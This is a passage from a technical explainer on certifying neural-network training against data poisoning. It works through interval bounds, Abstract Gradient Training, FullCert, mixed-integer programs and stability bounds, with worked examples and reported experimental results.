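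Collecting terms fixes the problem here, because each unknown appears only once in (1 − α)θ + αy. In a neural network, the gradient depends on θ through layers of products and ReLUs, and there's no such rearrangement. Inference-time methods have the same problem, as the example with h₁ and h₂ showed, but developers can train a network to have tight bounds. In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz and colleagues note that this remedy isn't available when certifying training, because the slack accumulates during training itself.

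The one-weight model also shows how ignoring the fact that the same example returns can inflate the radius. With α = 0.1 the radius is unaffected, because an attacker who wants a high θ wants a high label at every step anyway. With α = 1.5, training still converges, but each step overshoots and reverses the sign of the old error (1 − α = −0.5). A single fixed label then gives a final radius of 0.1, while an attacker who could choose a new label at every step could reach 0.3 by alternating high and low labels. Even a perfect step-by-step method would therefore report three times the true radius.

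### Three weights

One might hope that solving each step exactly would be enough. The next example has a linear model with three features, trained by least squares on the whole dataset at once. Each feature has an average square of 1, and each pair has a correlation of 0.8. The features are clean and only the labels are uncertain. All that the labels contribute to the gradient is three numbers c₁, c₂ and c₃, where cⱼ is the average over the training examples of feature j times the label. Suppose each can be off by up to η. With α = 0.1, the update for the first weight is

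θ₁′ = θ₁ − 0.1(θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ + 0.8θ₃ − c₁) = 0.9θ₁ − 0.08θ₂ − 0.08θ₃ + 0.1c₁,

and the other two look the same with the indices swapped.

Training is stable, in that two runs with the same c but different weights always get closer. If the weights differ by the same amount in all three coordinates, each step multiplies the difference by 0.74. If the three differences add up to zero, each step multiplies them by 0.98. Every other difference is a sum of these two kinds, so it shrinks too.

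Now put a box of radius r around the weights and compute the exact range of θ₁′ over this box. The highest value comes from setting θ₁ as high as possible and θ₂ and θ₃ as low as possible, which gives

r′ = 0.9r + 0.08r + 0.08r + 0.1η = 1.06r + 0.1η.

So the box grows by 6% a step although training contracts. After 100 steps its radius is about 564η, while the true radius is about 5.7η. (Naive intervals would multiply the radius by 1.26 at every step and end at around 4 billion η.)

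In this example, all of the excess comes from boxing the weights between steps, because the true radius would still be 5.7η if the attacker could pick new errors at every step. Within a step, the limits for each weight are exactly what the old box allows. Ignoring the new uncertainty from c, the only corner of the old box that sends θ₁ to 1.06r is (r, −r, −r), and it sends the other two weights to −0.9r. But the new box also contains the corner (1.06r, −1.06r, −1.06r), which nothing in the old box leads to. The next step starts from that corner, so the error grows again.

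Correlations much smaller than 0.8 can also cause this. If there are d features and every pair has correlation ρ, the box grows whenever (d − 1)ρ is greater than 1. With 1,000 features, a correlation just over 0.001 is enough.

Sosnin and colleagues measured both faults on a small classifier with 10 weights, which they trained for 14 steps on 128 points, one of which could have a flipped label. The final intervals for the weights had a total width of 339.7 with plain intervals, 198.5 when they solved each step exactly and drew a box afterwards, and 15.3 when they solved all 14 steps as one problem, without boxes in between. Part of the last improvement comes from allowing only one flipped label in the whole run, whereas the boxed version allows a different one in each batch. Still, most of the slack in this case arises between the steps rather than within them.

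### When interval bounds diverge

In *FullCert*, Lorenz and colleagues analyse when training with intervals can converge. They simplify the setting to gradient descent on the whole dataset, with a decreasing learning rate and a convex loss that has bounded gradients and a single optimum. They start with a hypothetical certifier that tracks the reachable set without over-approximation. It converges if and only if ordinary gradient descent converges on every allowed dataset, so if it fails to converge, the attacker could have stopped training from converging.

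For real certifiers they adapt a standard convergence proof, which follows the squared distance h between the weights θ and the optimum θ*. One step with learning rate λ and gradient g changes it by

h′ − h = −2λ(θ − θ*)·g + λ²g².

The second term is harmless if the gradients are bounded and the learning rate decreases at a suitable rate. The first term has to be negative, and for a single model it is, because in a convex problem the gradient points away from the optimum, so (θ − θ*)·g is positive. With intervals, θ, θ* and g are all ranges, and the product is certain to be positive only while the interval for the weights doesn't overlap the interval for the possible optima. Once they overlap, the calculation includes combinations that move away from the optimum, and the bounds start to diverge.

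The one-weight model behaves like this. Its optimum is the label, which lies in [0.9, 1.1]. At first, the lower limit for θ rises and the naive interval follows the true weights towards 1. At step 12 the interval is about [0.50, 0.93], which overlaps the range of labels for the first time. From step 13 on, the lower limit falls.

They also observe that the radius can never shrink, because the update is a subtraction and subtracting intervals adds their radii. The interval can't get narrower even if every reachable model converges perfectly.

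Lorenz and colleagues conclude that it helps to take fewer steps, which leaves less room for over-approximation and gives the attacker less real influence, and to take smaller steps, so that the interval does not reach the optimum too early. These two lessons conflict if one wants to train equally far. With α = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the one-weight model needs about 1,000 steps to get as close to the label as it did in 100, and the naive radius is then about 2,096 instead of 1,378. Stopping after 100 of the small steps gives a radius of only 0.17, but by then the weight has covered just 63% of the distance to the label. Both lessons amount to training less, because the product of the learning rate and the number of steps is roughly what matters in this example.

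Solving each step exactly, as Lorenz and colleagues do in *MIBP-Cert*, deals with the forgotten dependence but doesn't guarantee stable bounds, because the method still draws a box after every step. They argue that exact solving removes the problem because, in the convex case, the first term is negative for any particular θ in the box and any particular optimum, and an exact update also allows the bounds to shrink. They saw no divergence in their experiments. However, the three-weight example is convex and each step is solved exactly, yet its box grows without limit. Every model in the box gets closer to its optimum, but the new box also contains additional models that are further away.

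### What convexity makes possible

For well-behaved losses, one can bound the effect of a changed example by hand, without a box. This uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained model can change when one training example changes. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, derived stability bounds for stochastic gradient descent to explain why trained models do well on new data. They compare two runs with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, on datasets that differ in one example, and track the straight-line distance δ between the two weight vectors.

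They make three assumptions about the loss of every example, seen as a function of the weights:

- It is convex.
- Its gradient is never longer than L.
- It is β-smooth, which means that the gradients at two weight vectors differ by at most β times the distance between those vectors.

The learning rate must not exceed 2/β. If a step uses an example that both datasets share, δ cannot grow. Convexity means that the two gradients pull the weight vectors together or leave their distance alone, and the limit on the learning rate prevents them from overshooting. If the step uses the changed example, each run moves by at most αL, so δ grows by at most 2αL. In a dataset of N examples in random order, the changed one comes up at a given step with probability 1/N. The expected difference between the losses of the two final models on any example is therefore at most

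(2L²/N) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T),

where α_t is the learning rate at step t and T is the number of steps.

This is an average over random orders, whereas a training-time certificate is about one fixed order, but the argument about δ works for a fixed order too. Consider logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns a score into a probability. If all feature vectors, including the attacker's, have length at most 1, then L = 1 and β = 1/4. Suppose we train it for ten passes with α = 0.1 and batches of 100. An altered example adds at most 2 × 0.1 / 100 = 0.002 to δ each time it appears, or 0.02 over the whole run. If the attacker alters n examples in the dataset, the score of any test input moves by at most 0.02n. For n = 50 that is 1, so the predicted label is safe whenever the model gives it a probability of more than about 73%. This is a valid training-time certificate with a budget for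 the whole dataset, and it takes only a few lines of arithmetic because we don't have to consider which 50 examples the attacker picked.

Measuring distance in a straight line also gives a tighter bound in the three-weight example. Each step multiplies the distance between two runs by at most 0.98 and adds at most 0.1 × √3 × η. After 100 steps, this gives a bound of about 7.5η, close to the true 5.7η and far below the box's 564η. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, Hardt and colleagues get a bound of 2L²/(γN), which doesn't depend on the number of steps. This requires a constant learning rate of at most 1/β and training that keeps the weights inside a bounded region.

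Most of this does not hold for neural networks. Without convexity, a step on a shared example can multiply δ by up to 1 + αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 1 that is a factor of 1.1, the same growth as for naive intervals in the one-weight model. Hardt and colleagues still prove a bound for non-convex losses that grows more slowly than T, but it requires learning rates that fall at least as fast as c/t for some constant c. The bound also relies on random order, which means a run usually reaches the changed example only after many steps, when the learning rate is already small. A certificate for a fixed order can't use this, because the attacker may alter the first example. A network with ReLUs is also not β-smooth for any β, because its gradient jumps.

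### How hard is the problem in theory?

*MIBP-Cert* justifies its approximations by stating that computing tight bounds on the final model is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even for small networks. Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems of the form "is there an a such that, for every b, some easily checked condition holds?" Computer scientists believe that the hardest of these are harder than NP-complete problems, where the only question is whether a suitable a exists. The claim comes from Marro and Lombardi's *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023).

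Their theorem is about how hard it is to find weights that are robust to adversarial examples. Given a ReLU network with adjustable weights, an input x and a distance ε, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether some valid choice of weights makes the network give the same label to every input within ε of x. This problem involves no training data, and no training procedure determines the weights.

A training-time certificate has a simpler form, because it guarantees only that every allowed dataset leads to a model with property P. A single dataset can refute it, and anyone can check such a counterexample by running the training procedure on it, which is slow but not hard in the sense of complexity theory. Marro and Lombardi also prove a general result that applies here: finding an adversarial example for any classifier that runs in polynomial time is in NP. Training followed by a prediction on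 a fixed test input can be treated as one classifier whose input is the dataset. Finding a successful poisoning attack is then in NP, and proving that there is none is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have easily checked proofs. This assumes numbers of fixed precision and a training run whose length counts as part of the problem's size. Under these assumptions, the certification problem can't be Σ₂ᵖ-hard unless Σ₂ᵖ is no harder than coNP, which hardly anyone expects. The same holds if the attacker can also change the test input, because a counterexample is then a dataset together with an input. The problem would have the form in Marro and Lombardi's theorem if one asked instead whether some allowed dataset leads to a model that is robust at x.

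The problem is still hard, and a single training step is enough to make it so. Suppose the attacker can change the features of one example within a box, and training takes one step on that example with squared error. The network has one output, f(x̃), and the last thing it does is add a bias b. The step changes this bias to

b′ = b − 2α(f(x̃) − y).

Finding the lowest possible b′ means finding the highest possible output f(x̃) over the box, which is the NP-hard problem that inference-time verifiers solve. A tight bound on just one weight after one step is therefore at least as hard to compute as an inference-time certificate.

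In this sense, training-time certification does not belong to a worse class than inference-time certification, but it is much harder in practice because the problem is so much larger. In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz and colleagues count about (units + classes) × batch size yes-or-no decisions for each training step. For a network with 100 ReLUs, two classes and batches of 100, this gives 10,200 decisions per step, or more than 10 million for 1,000 steps. A certificate for one input of the finished network involves at most 100 uncertain ReLUs. Solvers can skip most combinations of decisions, but how many they can skip varies enormously. In the first two training steps of one of their experiments, the solver explored 4 branches with batches of 10 and ε = 0.01, and 174,552 with batches of 100 and ε = 0.1.

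## Interval bounds carried through every training step

Exact solving involves thousands of yes-or-no decisions at every training step. Interval methods avoid these decisions and can follow hundreds of steps with a small multiple of the normal computation, but their bounds are loose. In 2024, Sosnin and colleagues published an interval method called Abstract Gradient Training, and Lorenz and colleagues published one called FullCert. The two algorithms are essentially the same, except that they allow different changes to the data.

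The algorithm runs alongside ordinary training and keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight, [θ_L, θ_U]. The initial weights are known, so both limits start out equal to them. For each batch, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It bounds the network's output for each example, over all weights in the box and all allowed versions of the example.
2. It bounds the gradient of the loss with respect to that output.
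3. It carries these limits backwards through the network, which gives an interval for the gradient of every weight.
4. It combines the intervals of all examples in the batch into limits on the mean gradient.
5. It moves θ_L down by the learning rate times the upper limit of the mean gradient, and θ_U down by the learning rate times the lower limit.

The method can be proved sound by induction. If the box contains every reachable weight vector before a step, and the gradient limits hold for every model in the box and every allowed batch, then the new box contains every reachable weight vector after the step. The final box therefore encloses the whole reachable set. The same box can be used to certify any number of test inputs by bounding the model's output over the box for each one, but changing n or ε requires a new run.

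### One step in numbers

Suppose a network has one input x and one hidden unit h = ReLU(w·x), and predicts ŷ = v·h. Ordinary training has brought w and v to 1, but if earlier batches were poisoned, each could lie anywhere in [0.9, 1.1]. The next example has x = 2 and label y = 1, and the attacker may shift x by up to ε = 0.1.

In the forward pass, w·x lies between 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 and 1.1 × 2.1 = 2.31. This is always positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. Multiplying by v gives ŷ ∈ [1.54, 2.54].

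With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient at the output is ŷ − y, which lies in [0.54, 1.54]. If the attacker could also change the label by up to ν, this interval would grow by ν at each end.

In the backward pass, the gradient for v is (ŷ − y)·h, which lies in [0.92, 3.56]. The gradient for w is (ŷ − y)·v·x times the derivative of the ReLU. That derivative is 1 because the unit is certainly on, so this gradient also lies in [0.92, 3.56]. Without any uncertainty, both gradients would be 2. If the interval for w·x had contained zero, the derivative could have been 0 or 1, and the interval for w's gradient would have had to cover both cases.

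Suppose this example is the whole batch and the learning rate is 0.1. The new interval for w goes from 0.9 − 0.356 to 1.1 − 0.092, or about [0.54, 1.01], around the ordinary value of 0.8. The weights actually reachable from the old box lie in [0.65, 0.95]. The gradient limits are exact here because every factor is positive. All the excess width comes from the final subtraction, which treats w and its gradient as unrelated, as in the one-weight model.

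Real layers multiply whole matrices. For a single product one can try the four combinations of limits and keep the smallest and largest results, but graphics processors are much faster at ordinary matrix multiplication. Both groups therefore use a method by Siegfried Rump that works with midpoints and half-widths. If the matrices A and B have midpoints m_A and m_B and half-widths r_A and r_B, their product has

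midpoint m_A·m_B and half-width (|m_A| + r_A)·r_B + r_A·|m_B|.

This takes three ordinary matrix products. If the weights A are fixed, r_A is zero and the half-width becomes |m_A|·r_B, which is the rule for IBP at inference time. The formula can give an interval that is slightly too wide. For w·x it gives [1.69, 2.31], because it centres the interval on 2, whereas the true interval is centred on 2.01.

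### Why several classes make the bounds worse

Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of this loss with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. A class has its lowest probability when its own score is at the lower limit and the other scores are at their upper limits. Both groups use this to get limits that are exact for each class on its own.

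However, these limits together allow impossible combinations of probabilities. If there are ten classes and each score lies in [−1, 1], each probability lies between about 1.5% and 45%. The intervals allow all ten classes to have a probability of 45% at once, although the probabilities must add up to 100%. The backward pass then multiplies these impossible combinations by the weights of every earlier layer. A two-class model avoids this problem because it can use a single score and a single probability. Sosnin and colleagues report that their guarantees are weaker for several classes than for two classes or for regression.

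Label flips also produce wide intervals, because a flip changes the gradient at the output by a whole unit. Sosnin and colleagues trained a classifier with 128 hidden units on the half-moons data, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. Flipping five labels per batch loosened the bounds about as much as slightly shifting the features of 200 examples. In regression, feature changes loosen the bounds more than label changes when ε and ν are equal, because a changed feature affects both the forward and backward passes, while a changed label enters only the backward pass.

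### Combining the gradients of a batch

Suppose a batch has four examples, and their gradients for some weight are 1, 2, −1 and 0. The mean is 0.5. If the attacker alters an example, its gradient can be anywhere in [0, 3], [1, 2.5], [−2, 1] or [−1, 1] respectively. In FullCert the attacker may alter every example, so averaging the lower limits and the upper limits bounds the mean gradient within [−0.5, 1.875].

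If the attacker may alter only one example (n = 1), this is much too pessimistic. Altering an example can raise its gradient by at most 2, 0.5, 2 or 1, depending on which of the four it is, so the sum of the gradients can rise from 2 to at most 4. Each gradient can fall by at most 1, so the sum is at least 1. Dividing by four, the mean gradient lies in [0.25, 1].

In general, let uᵢ be the upper limit of example i's gradient if the attacker leaves it alone, and ũᵢ the upper limit if the attacker may alter it. For a batch of b examples, the upper limit of the mean is

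(1/b) · ( Σ uᵢ + the sum of the n largest values of ũᵢ − uᵢ ).

The lower limit works the same way, with the n largest decreases. The limits uᵢ are needed because even an unaltered example has an uncertain gradient once the weights are uncertain. Suppose earlier poison makes each of the four gradients uncertain by a further 0.1 in both directions. The mean then lies in [0.15, 1.1]. The budget n limits the damage from poison in the current batch, but uncertainty from earlier batches affects all four examples in full. A larger batch dilutes the effect of the n altered examples but does not reduce the uncertainty from earlier batches.

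The algorithm applies this rule to each weight separately. This is sound because the n examples an attacker alters can't raise any weight's gradient by more than the n worst examples for that weight would. But a network with 11 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output has 651 weights, and the bounds allow a different set of n poisoned examples for each, which no real attacker can achieve. Sosnin and colleagues accept this because intervals can't represent the constraint that the same n examples must be used for every weight.

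For removal, the highest possible mean is the mean of the b − n largest gradients. Removing one of the four examples above can raise the mean to 1 (by dropping the −1) or lower it to 0 (by dropping the 2). This rule uses only gradients already in the batch, so it needs no bounds on altered examples. In a comparison using logistic regression on 3,000 half-moons points, removal gave the tightest certificates and substitution the loosest.

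The budget is per batch because the box records which weights are possible, but not how many examples the attacker had to alter to make them possible. The calculation therefore has to allow all n changes again at the next batch. This loosens the bounds only a little if each batch is the whole dataset, since the same n then applies to the whole dataset, but it can loosen them a great deal if batches are small.

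Intervals can also work without assuming a fixed data order. Sosnin and colleagues note that one can take the extreme gradients over the entire dataset at each step instead of over the batch. Every step would then require bounds for all the training examples, and the limits would be much looser.

### Clipping for arbitrary new examples

The batch rule needs a limit on the gradient of an altered example, and an arbitrary new example has none. Clipping supplies one. With every gradient entry cut to between −κ and κ, the worst that an attacker can do to the upper limit is to throw out the n examples with the smallest gradients and put in n examples with gradient κ. The upper limit is therefore

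(1/b) · ( the sum of the b − n largest uᵢ + nκ ),

and the lower limit is the sum of the b − n smallest lower limits, minus nκ, divided by b.

In the four-example batch with κ = 2, clipping changes none of the original gradients. Replacing one example can raise the mean to (1 + 2 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1.25 or lower it to (1 − 1 + 0 − 2)/4 = −0.5. With κ = 1, the range of possible means shrinks to [−0.25, 0.75], but clipping also cuts the clean gradient of 2 to 1, so the mean without poison falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

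Developers who train models with privacy guarantees already clip gradients, but usually by length, shrinking the whole gradient vector by a common factor if it is too long. Sosnin and colleagues clip each entry separately because this works better with intervals. A common factor depends on all the entries at once, and intervals don't track how entries depend on each other. A certificate computed with entry-wise clipping therefore doesn't apply to a pipeline that clips by length.

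### Linear bounds when the weights are uncertain

CROWN's linear bounds are tighter than interval bounds for a fixed network, so they might help here too. Sosnin and colleagues extended CROWN to networks whose weights are intervals and used it for the forward pass.

CROWN works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with a straight line. To bound the output from above, it needs a line above the ReLU curve if the unit has a positive effect on the output, and a line below the curve if the effect is negative. With interval weights, the effect is also an interval. If this interval contains zero, neither line is valid for every model in the box. Sosnin and colleagues then replace the unit with constant upper and lower bounds, which discards its dependence on the inputs, as IBP does. Because the weight intervals widen during training, this will tend to happen to more and more units.

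The order of multiplication causes another difficulty. For a network without activation functions, IBP computes W₂(W₁x), starting from the input, while CROWN computes (W₂W₁)x, starting from the output. The results are the same for ordinary numbers, but for intervals either order can give the wider result.

Suppose a hidden unit computes the difference of two inputs, 3 and 1, so h = 2, and its output weight w lies in [0.9, 1.1]. Propagating bounds forwards gives an output of 2w, which lies in [1.8, 2.2]. Propagating them backwards writes the output as w·3 − w·1. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies of w as if they could vary independently, so it returns [1.6, 2.4], which is twice as wide.

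Suppose one uncertain input x ∈ [1, 3] feeds two hidden units that each pass it on unchanged, and the output is their difference, which is always zero. Propagating the interval forwards gives [1, 3] − [1, 3] = [−2, 2], while working backwards from the output gives (1 − 1)·x = 0, which is exact.

So IBP doesn't account for dependence through shared inputs, and the backward order doesn't account for dependence through shared weights. At inference time the weights are fixed numbers, so only the dependence through shared inputs matters. When inputs and weights are both uncertain, either method can give tighter bounds. In tests on household power data, CROWN gave narrower weight intervals for deeper networks, and IBP was sometimes better for shallow, wide ones. Sosnin and colleagues therefore compute both in their other experiments and keep the tighter limit for each quantity.

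The backward pass uses only IBP. One could in principle run CROWN through both passes together, but its linear bounds on the loss gradient are poor. For the function that turns scores into probabilities, they can be orders of magnitude looser than the trivial bounds of 0 and 1.

### Certificates when every example may change

Lorenz and colleagues tested FullCert on two small tasks with two classes each. One was Two-Moons, also called half-moons, with 1,000 training points. The other was MNIST 1/7, the ones and sevens from a standard set of handwritten digits, with 9,831 training images. They trained three-layer networks in batches of 100, for up to 100 passes. The attacker could shift every feature of every training example and of the test input by up to ε.

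Starting from random weights, FullCert reached a certified accuracy of 75% on Two-Moons with ε = 10⁻³, and 60% on MNIST 1/7 with ε = 10⁻⁴. Guessing gets about 50% on either task. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a shift of 10⁻⁴ is about a fortieth of the step between neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image. An attacker who has to supply ordinary image files can't make a change that small, so the MNIST result offers little practical protection. It does show that the bounds can remain informative through a real training run.

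Lorenz and colleagues first trained some models on 100 clean examples, then continued with certified training on the possibly poisoned data. The better a model was when the certified phase began, the higher its final certified accuracy. But when clean pretraining had already brought the model near its optimum, the certified phase improved it little.

They also varied ε on Two-Moons, using networks with two layers and ten random seeds for each value:

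| ε | Certified accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% ± 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 82.2% ± 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 71.5% ± 11.2 |
| 0.1 | 36.7% ± 14.8 |

The mean at ε = 0.1 is worse than guessing because a prediction without a proof counts as a failure. The growing spread suggests that the bounds diverge for only some seeds.

Other settings made less difference. At ε = 0.01, learning rates from 0.01 to 10 gave between 71% and 75%. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that a high rate helps a little because training then needs fewer steps. Networks with 10, 20, 30 and 40 units per layer reached 71.5%, 72.5%, 79% and 63%. They attribute this to a trade-off, since wider networks are more capable but have looser bounds. The standard deviation between seeds at this ε is 11 points, so either pattern could be chance.

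Batch size hardly affected certified accuracy, which was 72.5% with batches of 50 or 100 and 70.5% with batches of 500 or 1,000. This makes sense because the attacker alters every example in the batch, whatever its size.

### Certificates when only some examples may change

With a fixed n, larger batches help. Sosnin and colleagues trained small regression networks on about two million records of household electricity consumption, in one pass of about 200 steps with batches of 10,000. They tracked upper and lower bounds on the mean squared error over the test set. The bounds loosened as n, ε or ν increased. For a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, they stayed informative even at n = 10,000, where the attacker can alter every record slightly.

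They then fixed the attack at n = 100 and ε = 0.01 and varied the network and training settings. Wider and deeper networks had looser bounds, and a higher learning rate made both the model and its bounds change faster. Larger batches tightened the bounds. With ten times the batch size, the n altered examples move the weights only a tenth as far in each step. Part of this gain comes from a weaker attacker, though, since one pass then has a tenth as many batches and allows a tenth as many changes in total.

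A budget of 100 altered records per batch covers an attacker who alters about 20,000 of the two million records, as long as no batch contains more than 100 of them. If the attacker can choose which records to alter, the same certificate covers only 100.

Sosnin and colleagues also attacked their own models to see how tight the bounds were. On the household data, with n = 2,000 and ε = 0.02, they picked random examples from each batch and optimised the changes to push chosen weights in a chosen direction. The poisoned runs stayed close to the clean one, while the certified boxes were much larger. Some of this gap may come from the attack, since a real attacker wouldn't pick examples at random, but the boxes also contain combinations of weights that no attack can produce.

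Their larger experiments certify only fine-tuning. One trains a network to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, using OCTMNIST, a set of about 97,000 scans. The network has two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the image, and a dense layer of 100 units. They first trained it without the rarest abnormal class, drusen (deposits under the retina). Then they added the drusen scans as possibly poisoned data and retrained only the dense layer, in batches of 6,000.

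Freezing the early layers keeps their weights exact, but a change to an image still passes through them. The pretraining therefore used a robust method that makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. This method is the usual kind of "certified training", used here to help obtain a training-time certificate.

Once the certified accuracy falls below the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, the developer has no guarantee that using the new data is better than leaving it out. With label flips alone, this happened at about 600 flips per batch. That is 20% of the drusen scans if they make up half of each batch, as the paper's main text says, or a third if they make up 30%, as an appendix says. With changes to the images alone, it happened at about 500 scans and ε = 0.02. Certificates against arbitrary new examples were weaker, and choosing κ involved a trade-off between certified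 and ordinary accuracy.

The other fine-tuning experiment uses PilotNet, a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. Sosnin and colleagues trained it on five videos, then fine-tuned its dense layers on a sixth with difficult lighting. An attacker could shift some of the recorded steering angles in the sixth video. Because the images were clean, the frozen convolutional layers produced exact numbers, and only the small dense layers needed intervals. Fine-tuning improved the predictions on the new video, but the certified error grew with the number of altered labels, at a rate that depended strongly on ν. The run took only a few steps, since it made two passes with batches of 10,000 from a dataset of about 31,600 images.

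These experiments typically use large batches and few steps. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes than developers would normally use. FullCert allows many more steps, but only with tiny changes to the data. In either case, the certificate applies to a training run chosen partly to suit the bounds, even where the update rule is ordinary.

### A comparison with an ensemble

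Sosnin and colleagues also compared their method with two others on the full MNIST task, with ten digits and an attacker who can only flip labels. They first reduced each image to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. This step ignores the labels, so flipped labels can't affect it. Each batch contained all 60,000 images, so the budget per batch was also the budget for the dataset. Training lasted three passes and therefore had three steps.

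Abstract Gradient Training had higher certified accuracy than a form of randomised smoothing for linear models, but only when the number of flips was small. Sosnin and colleagues found no setting in which their method beat an ensemble of 3,000 models trained on separate parts of the data.

Sosnin and colleagues took the competing methods' results from the original papers, and the ensemble's individual models were larger than their own network. The ensemble also needs 3,000 times the storage of a single model, and they put its total training time at about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for their network. But the ensemble is the better choice for someone who only wants the strongest guarantee against label flips and has enough computing power. The advantage of interval bounds is that they can analyse a single model that somebody already wants to use.

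### Running time

Interval versions of the matrix operations take at most four times as much computation as ordinary ones, so a training step with IBP should take at most about four times as long. For a network with m layers of n units and n outputs, CROWN's work per example grows with m²n³ instead of mn², which is roughly mn times as much.

Sosnin and colleagues say that their method typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. This is true of two of the four tasks they timed:

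| Training run | Ordinary | With bounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household power, one step | 0.12 s | 0.25 s | 2.1 |
| MNIST, one step | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 1.5 |
| OCTMNIST, one step | 0.10 s | 0.96 s | 9.6 |
| PilotNet, one step | 42 s | 53 s | 1.3 |
| FullCert on Two-Moons, 100 passes | 0.5 s | 7.6 s | 15 |
| FullCert on MNIST 1/7, one pass | 0.38 s | 2 s | 5.3 |

The low ratio for PilotNet is probably due to the frozen layers, which take up much of the running time and need no intervals. FullCert's ratios are higher partly because PyTorch, the standard software library that both groups build on, can't compute gradients of intervals automatically. Lorenz and colleagues had to write their own library for this, and it is less optimised. The width of the bounds limits these methods, rather than the running time, since even a 15-fold increase is small compared with the time an exact solver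 would take.

### Rounding errors

The soundness proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. To keep an interval sound, one has to round its lower limit down and its upper limit up after every operation. PyTorch doesn't support this and rounds to the nearest available number, so a computed lower limit can be slightly above the true one. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but believe the effect is negligible in practice and point out that earlier certification tools have the same limitation.

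Rounding error probably does not invalidate the bounds in most cases. In the usual 32-bit format, a single operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the intervals are mostly far wider than that. The risk is greatest where the intervals are narrow, such as at the start of training or with a very small ε. Errors can also add up over the thousands of steps in a training run, unlike in a single prediction.

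Interval limits can also overflow. The exponential function in the cross-entropy loss exceeds the 32-bit range once its input passes about 88, and interval limits can reach that value long before ordinary scores do. Lorenz and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a constant before taking exponentials, with separate constants for the lower and upper limits.

A strict certificate would also have to allow for rounding during training, since the developer deploys the weights the computer produced rather than those exact arithmetic would have given. Interval weights are well suited to this. Sosnin and colleagues mention that researchers had already combined them with linear bounds to make inference-time certificates sound under floating-point arithmetic. One could similarly widen each interval during training by the largest possible rounding error, though this would make the bounds slightly looser.

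## Mixed-integer programs over one, several or all training steps

Interval methods lose precision within each training step and again between steps, where they keep only a box around the weights. A mixed-integer program can describe a step exactly, so precision is lost only between steps. Solving several steps in one program requires fewer boxes, and solving the entire run in one program requires none. But every added step makes the program larger, so the main choice is how many steps to solve together.

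The linear model with three correlated features shows how much this can matter. If the certifier solves each step exactly and then draws a box, the box grows by 6% a step although training contracts. Suppose it solves w steps together instead. Over these steps, a weight's old value affects its new value by a factor of (2 × 0.98ʷ + 0.74ʷ)/3, and each of the other two weights affects it by −(0.98ʷ − 0.74ʷ)/3. In the worst corner of the old box all three effects add up, so each window multiplies the old radius by

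(4 × 0.98ʷ − 0.74ʷ) / 3.

This factor is above 1 for windows of up to 13 steps, so the box grows without limit. From 14 steps on it is below 1. The radius after 100 steps, including the uncertainty that the labels add along the way, is:

| Steps solved together | Radius after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 564η |
| 5 | 44η |
| 10 | 15η |
| 20 | 8.4η |
| 50 | 6.1η |
| 100 | 5.7η (the true value) |

### What the program contains

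An inference-time program has variables for the activations and a binary variable for each ReLU that could be active or inactive, while the weights are constants. A training program repeats these variables for every example in every batch it covers, and it treats the weights as variables too.

So do the training data. If an example has features xᵢ, its altered version x̃ᵢ must satisfy

xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ,

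where the switch sᵢ is 1 if the attacker alters the example and 0 otherwise. A similar constraint lets the label change only if sᵢ = 1, and the sum of all sᵢ must not exceed n. If the program covers several passes through the data, the same x̃ᵢ appears in each pass, so the attacker has to choose one version of the example and keep it. The budget n also applies to all the covered steps together, not to each batch separately.

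The forward pass now multiplies unknown weights by unknown activations, so the solver has to do more than try values of the binary variables. It also has to split the ranges of continuous variables into smaller pieces and bound the products on each piece.

The backward pass reuses the ReLU switches. The gradient at a unit's input is the unit's switch a times the gradient at its output, so the gradient passes through unchanged when a is 1 and becomes zero when a is 0. This adds products but no new yes-or-no decisions.

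The gradient of the loss is the remaining piece. Cross-entropy doesn't fit exactly into a program of this kind, so both groups use the hinge loss for classification. Let the label ỹ be 0 or 1, and let m = 2ỹ − 1, which is −1 or +1. For an output score ŷ, the loss is

max(0, 1 − mŷ).

This is a ReLU applied to 1 − mŷ, so it needs one more switch q, equal to 1 when 1 − mŷ is positive. In that case the loss is 1 − mŷ, and its derivative with respect to ŷ is −m. Otherwise the loss is constantly zero and so is its derivative. The gradient at the output is therefore

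−(2ỹ − 1) · q.

In *Exact Certification*, Sosnin and colleagues print −2ỹq instead, which appears to be a mistake. That form would double the gradient of every example with label 1 and give examples with label 0 no influence on training. *Abstract Gradient Training*, which uses the labels −1 and +1, has the correct form.

The weight update itself is a linear constraint.

### The two-input example during training

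The network with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and output ŷ = −h₁ + h₂ is now in its first training step. The training example is (1, 1) with label +1, and the attacker can change each input by up to 1. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − ŷ), so its gradient with respect to ŷ is −1 when ŷ is below 1 and 0 when ŷ is above 1.

Exact reasoning gives a score ŷ ∈ [−4, 0]. The score never reaches 1, so the gradient is −1 for every version of the example. IBP gives [−4, 2], which includes scores above 1, so its bound on the gradient is [−1, 0]. Suppose the network also adds a bias to its output, initially zero. One step with learning rate α raises this bias by exactly α, but IBP only bounds the increase between 0 and α.

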